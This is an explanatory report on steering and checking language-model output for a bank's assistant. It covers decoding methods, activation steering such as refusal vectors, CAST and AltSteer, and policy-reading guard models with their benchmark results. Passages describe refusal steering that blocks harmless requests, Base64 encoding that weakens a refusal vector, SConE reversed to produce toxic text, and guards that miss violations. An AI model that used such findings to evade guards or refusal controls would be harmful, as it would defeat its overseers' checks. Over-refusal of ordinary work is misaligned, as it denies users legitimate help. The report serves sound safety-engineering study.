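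GeDi (2021) replaced the classifier with a small language model trained on labelled text. This model compares how likely the text is under the wanted label and under the unwanted one, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability for each token. DExperts (2021) used two extra models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text, and added the difference between their logits:

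new logit = original logit + α × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all need extra trained models. A bank that chose one of these methods to avoid fine-tuning would still have to collect examples and train a model, although that model could be much smaller than the main one.

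Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, showed that many such methods are special cases of one calculation, a weighted sum of log-probabilities. The terms in the sum can come from the same model with different prompts, which avoids extra training. If M is the model with its normal prompt and M_plain is the same model told to write plainly, the bank could use:

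2 × M_plain − M

The formula exaggerates whatever the instruction changed. Suppose the instruction raises "charge" from 0.50 to 0.65, lowers "levy" from 0.30 to 0.15 and leaves "impose" at 0.20. The formula squares each new probability, divides it by the old one and rescales the results. "Charge" ends up at 0.75, "levy" at 0.07 and "impose" at 0.18. The bank could weaken the effect by using a weight of 1.5 instead of 2, and adjusting a number is much easier than adjusting wording such as "write fairly plainly". Longer formulas can control several attributes at once, although the controls can interfere with one another.

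Every extra term in a formula adds computation for each token. Dekoninck and colleagues run classifiers only on the model's most likely tokens, because testing the whole vocabulary would take too long. They also use the faster terms to generate several tokens, then use the slower terms to check them all at once. This reduced the number of model calls by up to 67 per cent.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

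All these methods commit to one token at a time, so a bad start is hard to undo. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, instead keep several drafts going at once and repeat three steps:

1. Extend. The software adds a token to each draft, using a mask for any rule that it can check cheaply.
2. Reweight. It multiplies each draft's weight by Z, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed. It also adjusts the weight according to checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing a piece of code.
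3. Resample. It draws a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so good drafts multiply and bad ones disappear.

The reweighting corrects the distortion. Suppose nine of ten drafts of the complaint summary start with "The" and one starts with "Overdraft". At the eighth word, the mask allows only the closing quotation mark, which the model gives a probability of 0.01 in each of the nine drafts and 0.90 in the other. Weighted by these probabilities, the nine drafts have a combined weight of 0.09 and the "Overdraft" draft has 0.90. The "Overdraft" draft's share is 0.90 / 0.99, or 91 per cent, which is the correct figure.

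The method can only select from the drafts it has. There is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten drafts starts with "Overdraft", and in that case reweighting them cannot produce one that does.

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten drafts in four domains. The models had to write the goal of a planning problem in a formal language, propose drug-like molecules, write data-science code in Python, and turn questions into database queries. The slow checks included simulating a plan and running the code on a test case. The smaller model had 1 billion weights and the larger 8 billion, except in data science, where they had 8 billion and 70 billion. All scores are out of 1:

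| Domain | Smaller model with the method | Larger model alone | Larger model with a mask | Larger model with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.517 | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data science | 0.285 | 0.213 | Not tested | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.348 | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

Loula and colleagues report that their method lets small models outperform models more than eight times larger. This holds in three of the four domains, and only when the larger model doesn't use the method. When both use it, the larger model always does better. The models are also older ones, and some of the small models' winning scores are low. In planning, the small model gets the goal right only one time in eight, which is too unreliable to be useful.

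Most of the improvement came from the slow checks and the resampling. Correcting the distortion helped less. For example, it raised the larger model's score on database queries from 0.559 to 0.597. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort ordinary prose more than it distorts code.

The slow checks took up to about 31 milliseconds per token, which would add about six seconds to a 200-token answer. That excludes the extra work of generating ten drafts instead of one, although suitable hardware can generate them in parallel. The bank also could not show the customer an answer as the model writes it, because the software might later drop that draft.

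### Steering by lookahead and by word statistics

None of the four domains involved tone or topic. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) introduce SConE, a method for controlling both. They criticise sequential Monte Carlo because it needs many drafts, which may all descend from the same one or two after a few rounds of resampling.

SConE takes the language model's ten most likely next tokens and uses a small, fast model to sketch a possible continuation for each. These sketches need not be good prose. A classifier then scores each sketch for the desired attribute. Scoring every alternative wording would take too long, so SConE estimates the average score of similar continuations from the classifier's gradient, which shows how the score would change with small changes to the text. It then reweights the ten tokens using these estimates.

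Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on Llama-3.2 1B with 400 openings, half of them toxic. For each opening, the model wrote ten continuations of up to 25 tokens. Without control, 37.25 per cent of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. Writing ten versions of each continuation and keeping the one with the best classifier score reduced this to 2.75 per cent, and SConE reduced it to 0.25 per cent. Both methods made the text slightly less fluent.

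SConE's advantage was greater when the wanted content was rare. When the researchers reversed the goal and asked for toxic text, SConE succeeded for 93.75 per cent of openings, compared with 62.5 per cent for keeping the best of ten outputs. In a separate test of staying on topic, SConE raised the average score for finance and business from 95.79 to 99.70.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier both steered the text and scored it. SConE may have exploited the classifier's mistakes, and a human reader might have judged the text differently.

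An and colleagues' method, SWAI, guides generation with a table of token scores, without lookahead or extra models. The software prepares the table once from texts that people have already labelled, such as news articles rewritten at three reading levels. Each score measures how much more often a token appears at the wanted level than at the others, with an adjustment for rare tokens. At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores.

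Adding 1.5 to a logit multiplies the token's weight by about 4.5. If "charge" is in the favoured half and "levy" and "impose" are not, the probability of "charge" rises from 0.50 to 0.82. A table lookup takes almost no time.

GPT-4o rated 84.53 per cent of the texts SWAI produced with Llama-3.1 8B as matching the requested reading level. Prompting scored 37.11 per cent, GeDi 38.96 and DExperts 35.06, all close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The comparison with prompting is weak because An and colleagues used models not trained to follow instructions, which a bank would be unlikely to choose. Three human readers also found fewer matches than GPT-4o, recognising the intended level in 78.43 per cent of the elementary texts, 62.75 per cent of the intermediate ones and 72.55 per cent of the advanced ones.

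Accuracy depends on the strength setting. Adding 1.0 instead of 1.5 reduced accuracy to 64.67 per cent. Adding 2.0 or more also reduced it, because the model began to produce typical words that did not fit the sentence. The bank would have to find the right value for its own model and texts.

SWAI gives each token the same score wherever it appears. That suits reading level, since "levy" is a harder word than "charge" in most sentences, but not the ban on recommendations, because information and advice can use almost the same words. SConE can in principle tell them apart, since its classifier reads a whole continuation. However, Ahmed and colleagues tested it only on small models and short texts, and not on a rule as subtle as this one.

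### Access, delay and unfinished sentences

A bank that runs an open-weight model can use any of these methods, but it has far fewer options with a closed model, because the methods must change the next-token distribution at every step in response to what the model has just written. A provider's logit bias does not allow this, because the customer sets it once for the whole answer. Providers can run a mask on their own servers, but the Anthropic and xAI services covered in *The Format Tax* allowed this only for JSON. The bank could therefore enforce the layout of its complaint record but not the reading level of its letters.

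Delay depends on how much work the software does at each step. Masks and score tables add little delay. Lookahead adds more because, at every step, it sketches a continuation for each of ten candidate tokens and scores it with a classifier.

The ban on recommendations would remain difficult to enforce even with full access and no time limit. Before a mask can block a token, the software has to determine that no acceptable text could follow. But almost any unfinished sentence can end acceptably. "Buying this fund now would be" may continue with "a smart move" or with "a decision only you can make". A mask would have to let the sentence run until "smart", and if it blocked that word, the model could write "clever" instead.

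A soft constraint can act sooner, but only if a classifier can estimate from those six words how the sentence will end. If the estimate is too pessimistic, the assistant will also avoid harmless explanations that begin the same way.

Checking at the end of each sentence is more promising. Sequential Monte Carlo does not have to advance one token at a time, and in one experiment Loula and colleagues advanced it by whole lines of code. A bank could generate several drafts of each sentence and use a guard model to discard those that recommend something. Experiments on code do not show how well this would work in conversation, and checking single sentences would miss recommendations that build up over several. "Fund A has the lowest charges" and "Low charges matter most to long-term savers" are both facts, but a customer who has just described saving for retirement will take them together as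 advice. Catching this requires checking the whole answer alongside the customer's question.

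## Can content be controlled by changing the model's internal activations?

Masks and logit adjustments act after the model has scored the possible next tokens. An operator with access to the activations can intervene earlier, while the model is computing those scores. A quality such as plainness or refusal tends to appear as a consistent pattern in the activations, whichever words the model then uses, so a rule about meaning might be easier to apply there. Changing the activations does affect what models write, but researchers have tested this mostly on small models, and in the broadest comparison a written instruction worked better.

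### The Neural Programming Interface

An early example is the Neural Programming Interface, the small second network that Brown and colleagues used to adjust GPT-2's activations. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-2 writes a short stretch of text, and the software records the activations from two of its layers.
2. The second network reads these activations and calculates an amount to add to each one.
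3. GPT-2 runs again from the same starting text, with these amounts added.

To train the second network, the researchers ran GPT-2 hundreds of thousands of times on text from Wikipedia, Reddit and books, and labelled each result according to whether the target word appeared. Training then reduced the sum of three penalties:

loss = α × content + γ × fluency + β × stability

The content penalty is high when a classifier predicts that the altered activations will not produce the target word. The fluency penalty is high when another network can easily distinguish the altered activations from ordinary ones. The stability penalty grows with the distance between the altered activations and the originals.

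The main test was to make GPT-2 use the word "cat" in 1,000 continuations of unrelated text:

| Version | Outputs containing "cat" |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.00% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on 50,209 sentences containing "cat" | 0.20% |
| Interface trained on 691 examples | 33.3% |
| Interface trained on 70,227 examples | 47.6% |

This result is striking, but it is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions, so the experiment could not test simply asking the model to mention a cat. The researchers also used a small version of GPT-2, worked with very short texts and always took the most probable token. The fine-tuned model is a weak baseline, because learning from sentences about cats does not teach a model to bring cats into other subjects. Even the best version left the word out more than half the time, so it would be useless for enforcing a rule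 such as always giving the ombudsman's details.

Adjusting a word's probability when picking tokens is simpler than using the interface, and it kept the word out more often. On 500 openings that mentioned cats, it cut the share of outputs containing "cat" from 38.8 to 0.6 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the interface. Human raters also found its text more fluent. The bank should therefore ban competitors' names at the token level.

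The interface is more useful for qualities that no word list can capture. Versions trained to favour short and long words produced average word lengths of 2.90 and 4.10 letters respectively, compared with 3.82 for unmodified GPT-2. The short-word version could still use a long word where no short one would do. But the interface can also change the text too little or ruin it, so Brown and colleagues wanted further checks on its output.

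### Steering vectors

Most later methods replace the second network with a fixed steering vector. The operator collects texts that have the wanted quality and texts that lack it, records the activations at one layer for both sets, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average with the quality − average without it

While the model writes, the software adds this vector to the layer's activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

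h′ = h + αv

Suppose that a layer produces only two numbers for each token, where a real one produces thousands. In the bank's plain letters these numbers average (5, 4), and in its difficult letters (3, 3), so v = (2, 1). The assistant has written "If you miss a payment, we may", and the activations at this point are (2, 3). Suppose also that the rest of the model turns any activations (x, y) into three logits:

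- "levy": −x + 2y
- "charge": y
- "big": 2x − 2y

"Big" is a plain word, but it makes no sense here. The softmax gives these probabilities:

| Strength α | New activations | "levy" | "charge" | "big" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | (2.2, 3.1) | 70.9% | 28.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | (6, 5) | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| 8 | (18, 11) | under 0.1% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

A strength of 0.1 changes almost nothing, and "levy" remains the most likely word. A strength of 2 produces the wording the bank wants. At 8, the vector outweighs what the model had computed about the sentence and favours plain words in general, including those that do not fit. The activations (18, 11) are also far from those of any letter the bank used. A real model's later layers were not trained on such values, so its text can become repetitive or nonsensical.

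No single strength suits every sentence, since some are plain already. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, therefore calculate α separately for each token. Their method takes the largest value that keeps the steered activations within the range of 95 per cent of the examples with the wanted quality. Suppose that 95 per cent of the bank's plain letters lie within a distance of 2 from their average of (5, 4). Starting from (2, 3), the condition is:

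√((2α − 3)² + (α − 1)²) ≤ 2

The largest α that satisfies it is 2.27. If the activations had started at (4, 4), closer to those of a plain letter, the largest α would be 1.27. The real method also accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others.

On seven sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, this adaptive approach had a higher average score than fixed strengths for all six models tested. Gemma-2 9B scored 0.59 with the adaptive strength and 0.26 with the better of two fixed strengths. On refusal, however, Llama-3.1 8B scored lower with the adaptive strength (−0.19) than with a fixed one (0.22).

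### Steering only when a condition holds

A refusal vector added to every request makes a model refuse almost everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solve this with a second vector that acts as a switch. Their method, CAST, extracts a "condition vector" from examples of the requests that should trigger the rule, such as requests for legal advice, and from examples of other requests. It then computes:

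h′ = h + f × αv

The switch f is 1 if the activations match the condition closely enough and 0 otherwise. Cosine similarity measures how close the match is, and it depends on the direction of the activations but not their size. The software checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If it holds, the software adds the refusal vector at every later token.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones, for three of the models:

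| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every request | Refusal vector with a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

For Hermes and Zephyr, the condition kept most of the extra refusals of harmful requests and removed nearly all mistaken refusals. Qwen 1.5 32B already refused most harmful requests, so it gained much less.

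To enforce scope, the operator can reverse the same switch so that the model refuses everything that does not match the permitted subject. This worked even for kinds of request that were absent from the examples, and it worked better than a written instruction for most subjects. In OffTopicEval's scope tests, however, changing activations helped less than a one-sentence reminder. The reversed switch worked best when the permitted subject was unlike the others, so legal opinions were harder to isolate than hate speech. This is a problem for the bank, whose hard cases lie between two similar subjects, mortgage business and general financial guidance.

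CAST checks only the prompt, so it also cannot react to an answer that goes wrong halfway through. For example, asking how a fund works is a permitted request, so CAST would not steer the answer even if the assistant went on to praise the fund.

CAST is highly sensitive to its settings. The operator has to choose the layer at which to check the condition, the threshold, and whether values above or below the threshold count as a match. Useful thresholds lay between 0.0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr. An automatic search can find settings, but only ones that suit the examples it receives. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

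In *AltSteer*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used CAST's own search to choose a layer and a threshold for Llama-3.1 8B, then tested the model on ordinary mathematics problems, which the search had not included. The steering switched on for many of them, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 74.6 to 0.4 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.9 to 1.1 per cent. CAST competes with their own method, and a wider choice of harmless examples might have prevented the failure. But a bank's customers often ask for calculations, and a test set of complaints and investment questions would not have revealed the problem.

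### Offering help after a refusal

AltSteer, proposed by Kwon and colleagues, compares the activations with the refusal vector at every layer and turns steering on if the average similarity is above zero, so there is no threshold to search for. With this method, Llama-3.1 kept an accuracy of 74.3 per cent on GSM8K, but the check is cautious and detected only 76.5 per cent of harmful requests.

The method also tries to make refusals more useful. It adds a second vector, the difference between refusals that explain themselves and suggest a safe alternative and refusals that do neither. Before using this vector, the software removes the part of it that points in the same direction as the refusal vector. The two strengths then change as the answer grows, where i is the number of the current token and T the maximum length:

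refusal strength = r × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = a × (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama-3.1, r is 1.5, a is 1.0 and T is 512. By token 128, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. The answer therefore begins as a refusal and turns into an offer of help. The bank wants a similar answer when a customer asks for a fund recommendation: "I can't recommend a fund, but here are the charges for each."

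On four sets of harmful requests, AltSteer raised the share of Llama-3.1's answers that offered an alternative from 24.5 to 74.6 per cent. But the share of those alternatives that contained unsafe material also rose, from 8.6 to 18.0 per cent. Unsafe alternatives therefore went from about 2 per cent of all answers to about 13 per cent. For the bank, the equivalent would be an assistant that declines to recommend a fund and then hints at one in the alternative it offers. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives in 89.8 per cent of its answers, and AltSteer barely changed that share. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a refusal in a second pass may give better answers where the operator can accept the delay.

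### Changing fewer activations

CAST and AltSteer control when to steer, but then add the whole steering vector to the layer's activations. Many of those activations are unrelated to the unwanted content, and changing them can only damage the text. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two filters that select which activations to change.

The first filter, which the operator sets up in advance, keeps only the numbers whose values reliably differ between texts with and without the unwanted content. The second runs at every token. It models each number's values in the two kinds of text as two bell curves and calculates:

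p(unwanted | h) = p(h | unwanted) / (p(h | unwanted) + p(h | wanted))

The software changes the number only if the result is above one half. Suppose a number averages 4 in toxic text and 1 in harmless text, with the same spread in both. The software would change a current value of 3.2, because the toxic curve fits it better, but would leave a value of 1.5 alone.

Fereidouni and colleagues added these filters to CAST and to DSAS, an earlier method that adjusts the steering strength to how strongly the activations indicate unwanted content. Without steering, 6.52 per cent of Gemma-3 4B's continuations of risky prompts were toxic. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52 per cent, and DSAS with the filters reduced it to 0.48 per cent, with little loss of fluency or knowledge.

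Removing a topic was much harder. The researchers tried to stop models from referring to seven subjects, including football, babies and churches. DSAS alone reduced Gemma-3 4B's references to 68 per cent of their original level, and adding the filters reduced them only to 53 per cent. If a bank used this combination to keep its assistant off a forbidden subject, the assistant would still refer to it about half as often as before.

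The researchers also reported each method's results at the strength that gave the lowest score while keeping damage to the model within fixed limits. A bank has to choose the strength before it knows how customers will behave, so its results will probably be somewhat worse.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the vectors so far need examples of the wanted or unwanted content. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the activations without any labels. It is a network that rebuilds a layer's activations x from a much longer list of features z, most of them zero at any moment. Training minimises:

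‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. In some of the autoencoders available for Google's Gemma 2 models, only about ten of the roughly 131,000 features are active for a typical token.

To steer the model, the software sets one feature to a chosen value, rebuilds the activations and adds back whatever the autoencoder did not reproduce. If the bank could find a feature for "recommending a financial product", it could in principle hold that feature at zero. But someone first has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by having a language model write the labels.

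### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison of these methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Most methods received 144 examples per concept, written partly by GPT-4o-mini. The steered model then answered general instructions while working the concept into its replies. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

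A model judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the original instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any question makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing in the concept if the answer becomes nonsense. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

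| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning with a small adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A steering vector learned by training | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The simple steering vector described above | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A labelled feature | 0.165 |

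Prompting had the highest average score, and its lead was greater on the larger model. It scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while the simple steering vector scored 0.24 on both. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the gap would probably widen as newer models get better at following instructions. Stronger steering made every method worse at following the original instruction.

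The comparison only partly applies to the bank, because it tested whether a method could add a concept to the model's output, and most of the bank's rules prohibit content. Many of the tested concepts were also narrow and came from lists of autoencoder labels.

The same vectors were much better at recognising a concept than at producing it. Wu and colleagues measured the chance that a method would score a text with the concept above one without it. This chance was 94.2 per cent for the difference in means, slightly higher than the 92.9 per cent for asking a language model. If the bank can read its model's activations, it may get more from using them to detect recommendations than from using them to prevent recommendations.

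### A partial defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that this comparison had underrated sparse autoencoders because the autoencoders' features had poor labels. They labelled the features with posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with subjects such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag as its label if it was active in posts with that tag and inactive in most others. They kept at most 50 matches per forum and chose the steering strength separately for each one.

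With these labels, steering Gemma-2 9B on the subjects of several forums worked about as well as LoRA had in the original comparison. A control test using randomly chosen features with their old labels gave results close to the original low scores. So those low scores were largely due to the choice of features and labels.

Prompting still did better than feature steering, and its own scores rose with the new labels, perhaps because the model understood them more easily. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. For the bank, that training is a good reason to use instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as "controlled damage", and that damage makes it less useful in production than in research.

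The method selects the features that best match a subject, so it shows that some features steer well. It does not show that the bank would find a feature matching what it counts as a recommendation. An autoencoder's features do not cover everything the model can represent, and "baseball" is much easier to tag than the difference between information and advice.

### Reliability at a fixed strength

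An operator will normally set the strength once and leave it. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether simple steering methods remain reliable under that condition. They chose one strength for each method on separate data, then applied three tests:

- **Control:** does steering produce the wanted behaviour strongly and consistently on ordinary questions?
- **Usefulness:** does the model keep its scores on general tests of reading and knowledge?
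- **Robustness:** how much of the effect survives when the prompt assigns the model a role, changes the template or encodes the question?

For refusal, all eight reported combinations of four models and two methods failed the control test, while four passed the usefulness test and one passed the robustness test. The simple vector did raise the share of questions with the wanted answer from 66 to 78 per cent for Llama-2 7B, but the control test required a high level, a clear improvement and consistent results together.

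In the robustness tests, role prompts and new templates made little difference for refusal, and several combinations improved. The large falls came from Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Base64 cut the average probability of the wanted answer from 0.77 to 0.51 for Llama-2 7B with the simple vector, and all eight combinations ended up between 0.46 and 0.51. These small models probably could not decode the questions, in which case this test is little evidence of how robust steering is.

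The only combination that passed, Gemma 7B with the simple vector, started with a lower score. It fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83 per cent of its original score, while Llama-2 7B kept only 66 per cent. The robustness score was therefore higher for a control that was weak to begin with.

All the questions were multiple-choice, the models are old, and Ding and colleagues did not test conditional methods such as CAST. Their results are still a warning against judging a vector by how it performs on clean examples at its best strength. The bank should choose the strength first, then test the assistant on angry messages, long conversations and arithmetic without changing the strength.

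### The access that steering requires

All these methods read or change the activations while the model is running, so they cannot be used with the leading closed models. The bank therefore has to weigh any loss of quality from using an open-weight model against the benefit of this control.

A steering vector is also tied to the model it came from. When the bank changes models, it has to record new activations, extract new vectors and search again for the layers, thresholds and strengths. This takes far less computing than fine-tuning, and adding a vector while the model runs takes almost no extra computing. One copy of a model can also apply different vectors for different customers. But the bank still has to collect examples and test the result, which were the expensive parts of fine-tuning.

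An operator with this much access can also use LoRA or constrain the tokens directly, so steering should be compared with those methods as well as with prompting. It looks most promising for qualities that vary by degree, such as plain language, where the bank could adjust α without rewriting an instruction. The ban on recommendations looks like the least promising use, because none of these experiments tested a distinction as fine as the one between advice and information. A vector built from examples of each might capture little more than the confident tone that advice tends to have.

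## Can a separate model check the text against an application's rules?

A guard model checks requests and answers against a policy. It needs only text, whereas steering requires access to a model's activations. The bank can therefore use a guard with any assistant, including a closed one, and keep it when the main model changes. The newest guards read the policy at run time and can catch many violations of rules that were not in their training data. But they also flag acceptable answers, and when violations are rare, most of their alarms are false.

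### From draft to verdict

Suppose a customer who is saving for retirement asks the bank's assistant about two funds. The system then works as follows:

1. The assistant writes a draft: "Fund A has the lowest charges. Low charges matter most to long-term savers."
2. The guard receives the bank's policy, the conversation and the draft.
3. The guard returns a verdict, ideally with the number of the broken rule and a short explanation, such as "Rule 2: together, these statements recommend Fund A to this customer."
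4. Ordinary software acts on the verdict. It passes the draft to the customer, blocks it and shows a stock reply, or sends the explanation back to the assistant and asks for a new draft.

A new draft needs another check. For the scope rule, the guard can also judge the customer's message before the assistant writes anything.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Llama Guard and similar early guards learned a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm, but many of an organisation's rules are not on any such list. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. A fixed list can also be too strict, since a medical assistant must discuss anatomy that a general filter for sexual content might block.

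OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled under a policy, not from the policy itself. It has to infer from the labels what the policy allows. When the policy changes, somebody has to relabel the texts and train the classifier again.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard, instead takes the policy as input along with the text and reasons about both before it classifies the text. The bank can change a rule by editing a sentence in the policy. A hospital can use the same guard with a different policy, so one training run can serve many applications and avoid much of the repeated work that makes fine-tuning expensive.

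However, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. The bank might therefore train one for its ban on recommendations, which is important and rarely changes, and use a policy-reading guard for its other rules.

The policy also has to be written to suit the guard model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The guard can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens worked best. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduced accuracy.

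### Training a guard on 40,000 policies

To train a guard that could read new policies, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. The rules included "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". They combined these rules into 40,000 policies and generated conversations that followed or broke them.

GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. The guard then had to learn to judge the whole policy at once. People checked 743 of the harder training examples and agreed with 92.6 per cent of the labels. The separate test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and new rules, with a median of ten rules per policy.

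The main measure is the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of real violations that the guard flags) with precision (the share of flagged texts that are real violations):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reports results on the same test for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard with fixed categories. It flagged only six conversations, all of them real violations, and missed the other 261 violations. Its precision was therefore 100 per cent, but its recall was 2.25 per cent and its F1 score was 4.4 per cent.

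The results from Hoover and colleagues show how little a high score on ordinary safety tests says about following a new policy:

| Guard | F1 on new policies (%) | Average F1 on six safety tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a general model | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| DynaGuard-8B, verdict only | 72.5 | 79.6 |
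| DynaGuard-8B, with written reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |

LlamaGuard3 received the rules under an extra category called "Policy Violations", but made little use of them. Training on varied policies helped much more than training on ordinary safety data. Ordinary safety data raised Qwen3-4B's F1 score on DynaBench from 26.7 to 33.3 per cent, while the same amount of DynaBench training data raised it to 75.4 per cent.

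The guard's explanations can also help the main model correct its answers. Ministral-8B followed 57.3 per cent of the instructions in a standard test, and 63.8 per cent when it tried again after DynaGuard explained each violation it found. Three other guards produced no improvement.

### Naming every broken rule

A yes-or-no verdict does not tell the bank which rule to record or what to fix. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, therefore required guards to list every rule that a conversation had broken. They paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty:

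- **Level 0:** about 16 rules that the guard can judge separately.
- **Level 1:** about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions. For example, the bank might ban discussion of pensions except with customers who already have one.
- **Level 2:** about 33 rules expressed in invented terms, which the policy itself defines. The guard cannot rely on what it already knows about similar rules.

An answer counted as an exact match only if it listed every broken rule and no others.

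| Guard | Level 0 (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

These scores understate how well the guards would do in most applications. A guard that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96 per cent of the time would get all 16 right in only 52 per cent of cases, if its errors were independent. The conversations also broke five to seven rules on average, far more than a typical answer from the bank's assistant would. However, the scores leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9 per cent of the total for GPT-5.5.

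The drop at Level 1 matters more to the bank, since real policies have many exceptions. Judging one rule at a time almost removed the drop for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, but it takes about 29 checks per conversation. The researchers had also already grouped each rule with the relevant exceptions, which the bank would have to do itself.

Many of the Level 0 errors came from matching words without checking who said them or whether the sentence negated them. A guard with this fault might flag "I can't say that this fund is a good buy" because it contains "this fund is a good buy".

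Feng and colleagues trained their guard, AdaGuard, on pairs of examples that differ in either the policy or the conversation, but not both. AdaGuard checks agents' actions as well as text, and it identifies which rules were broken. The version with 8 billion weights listed exactly the right rules in 77.1 per cent of its 1,000 test cases.

That figure is hard to compare with the SafePyramid scores, because half the test cases contained no violation and an empty list counted as correct for those. A guard that never flagged anything would therefore score 50 per cent. The published figures imply that AdaGuard got the full list right in about 57 per cent of the cases that contained a violation.

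AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did better on the test built alongside their own training data. On AdaGuard's test, the 8-billion-weight version of AdaGuard gave the right yes-or-no verdict in 89.5 per cent of cases, and that of DynaGuard in 64.1 per cent. On DynaBench, DynaGuard's test, AdaGuard scored 76.8 per cent and DynaGuard 80.1 per cent, both below the general model GPT-5.2 at 83.1 per cent. The bank therefore can't choose a guard from published scores alone and has to test the candidates on its own conversations.

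### Does the guard follow the policy it reads?

A guard can give the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example because an answer sounds suspicious. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking conversations that broke a policy and deleting only the broken rules from the policy, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B gave the new correct verdict in 64 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36 per cent. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent.

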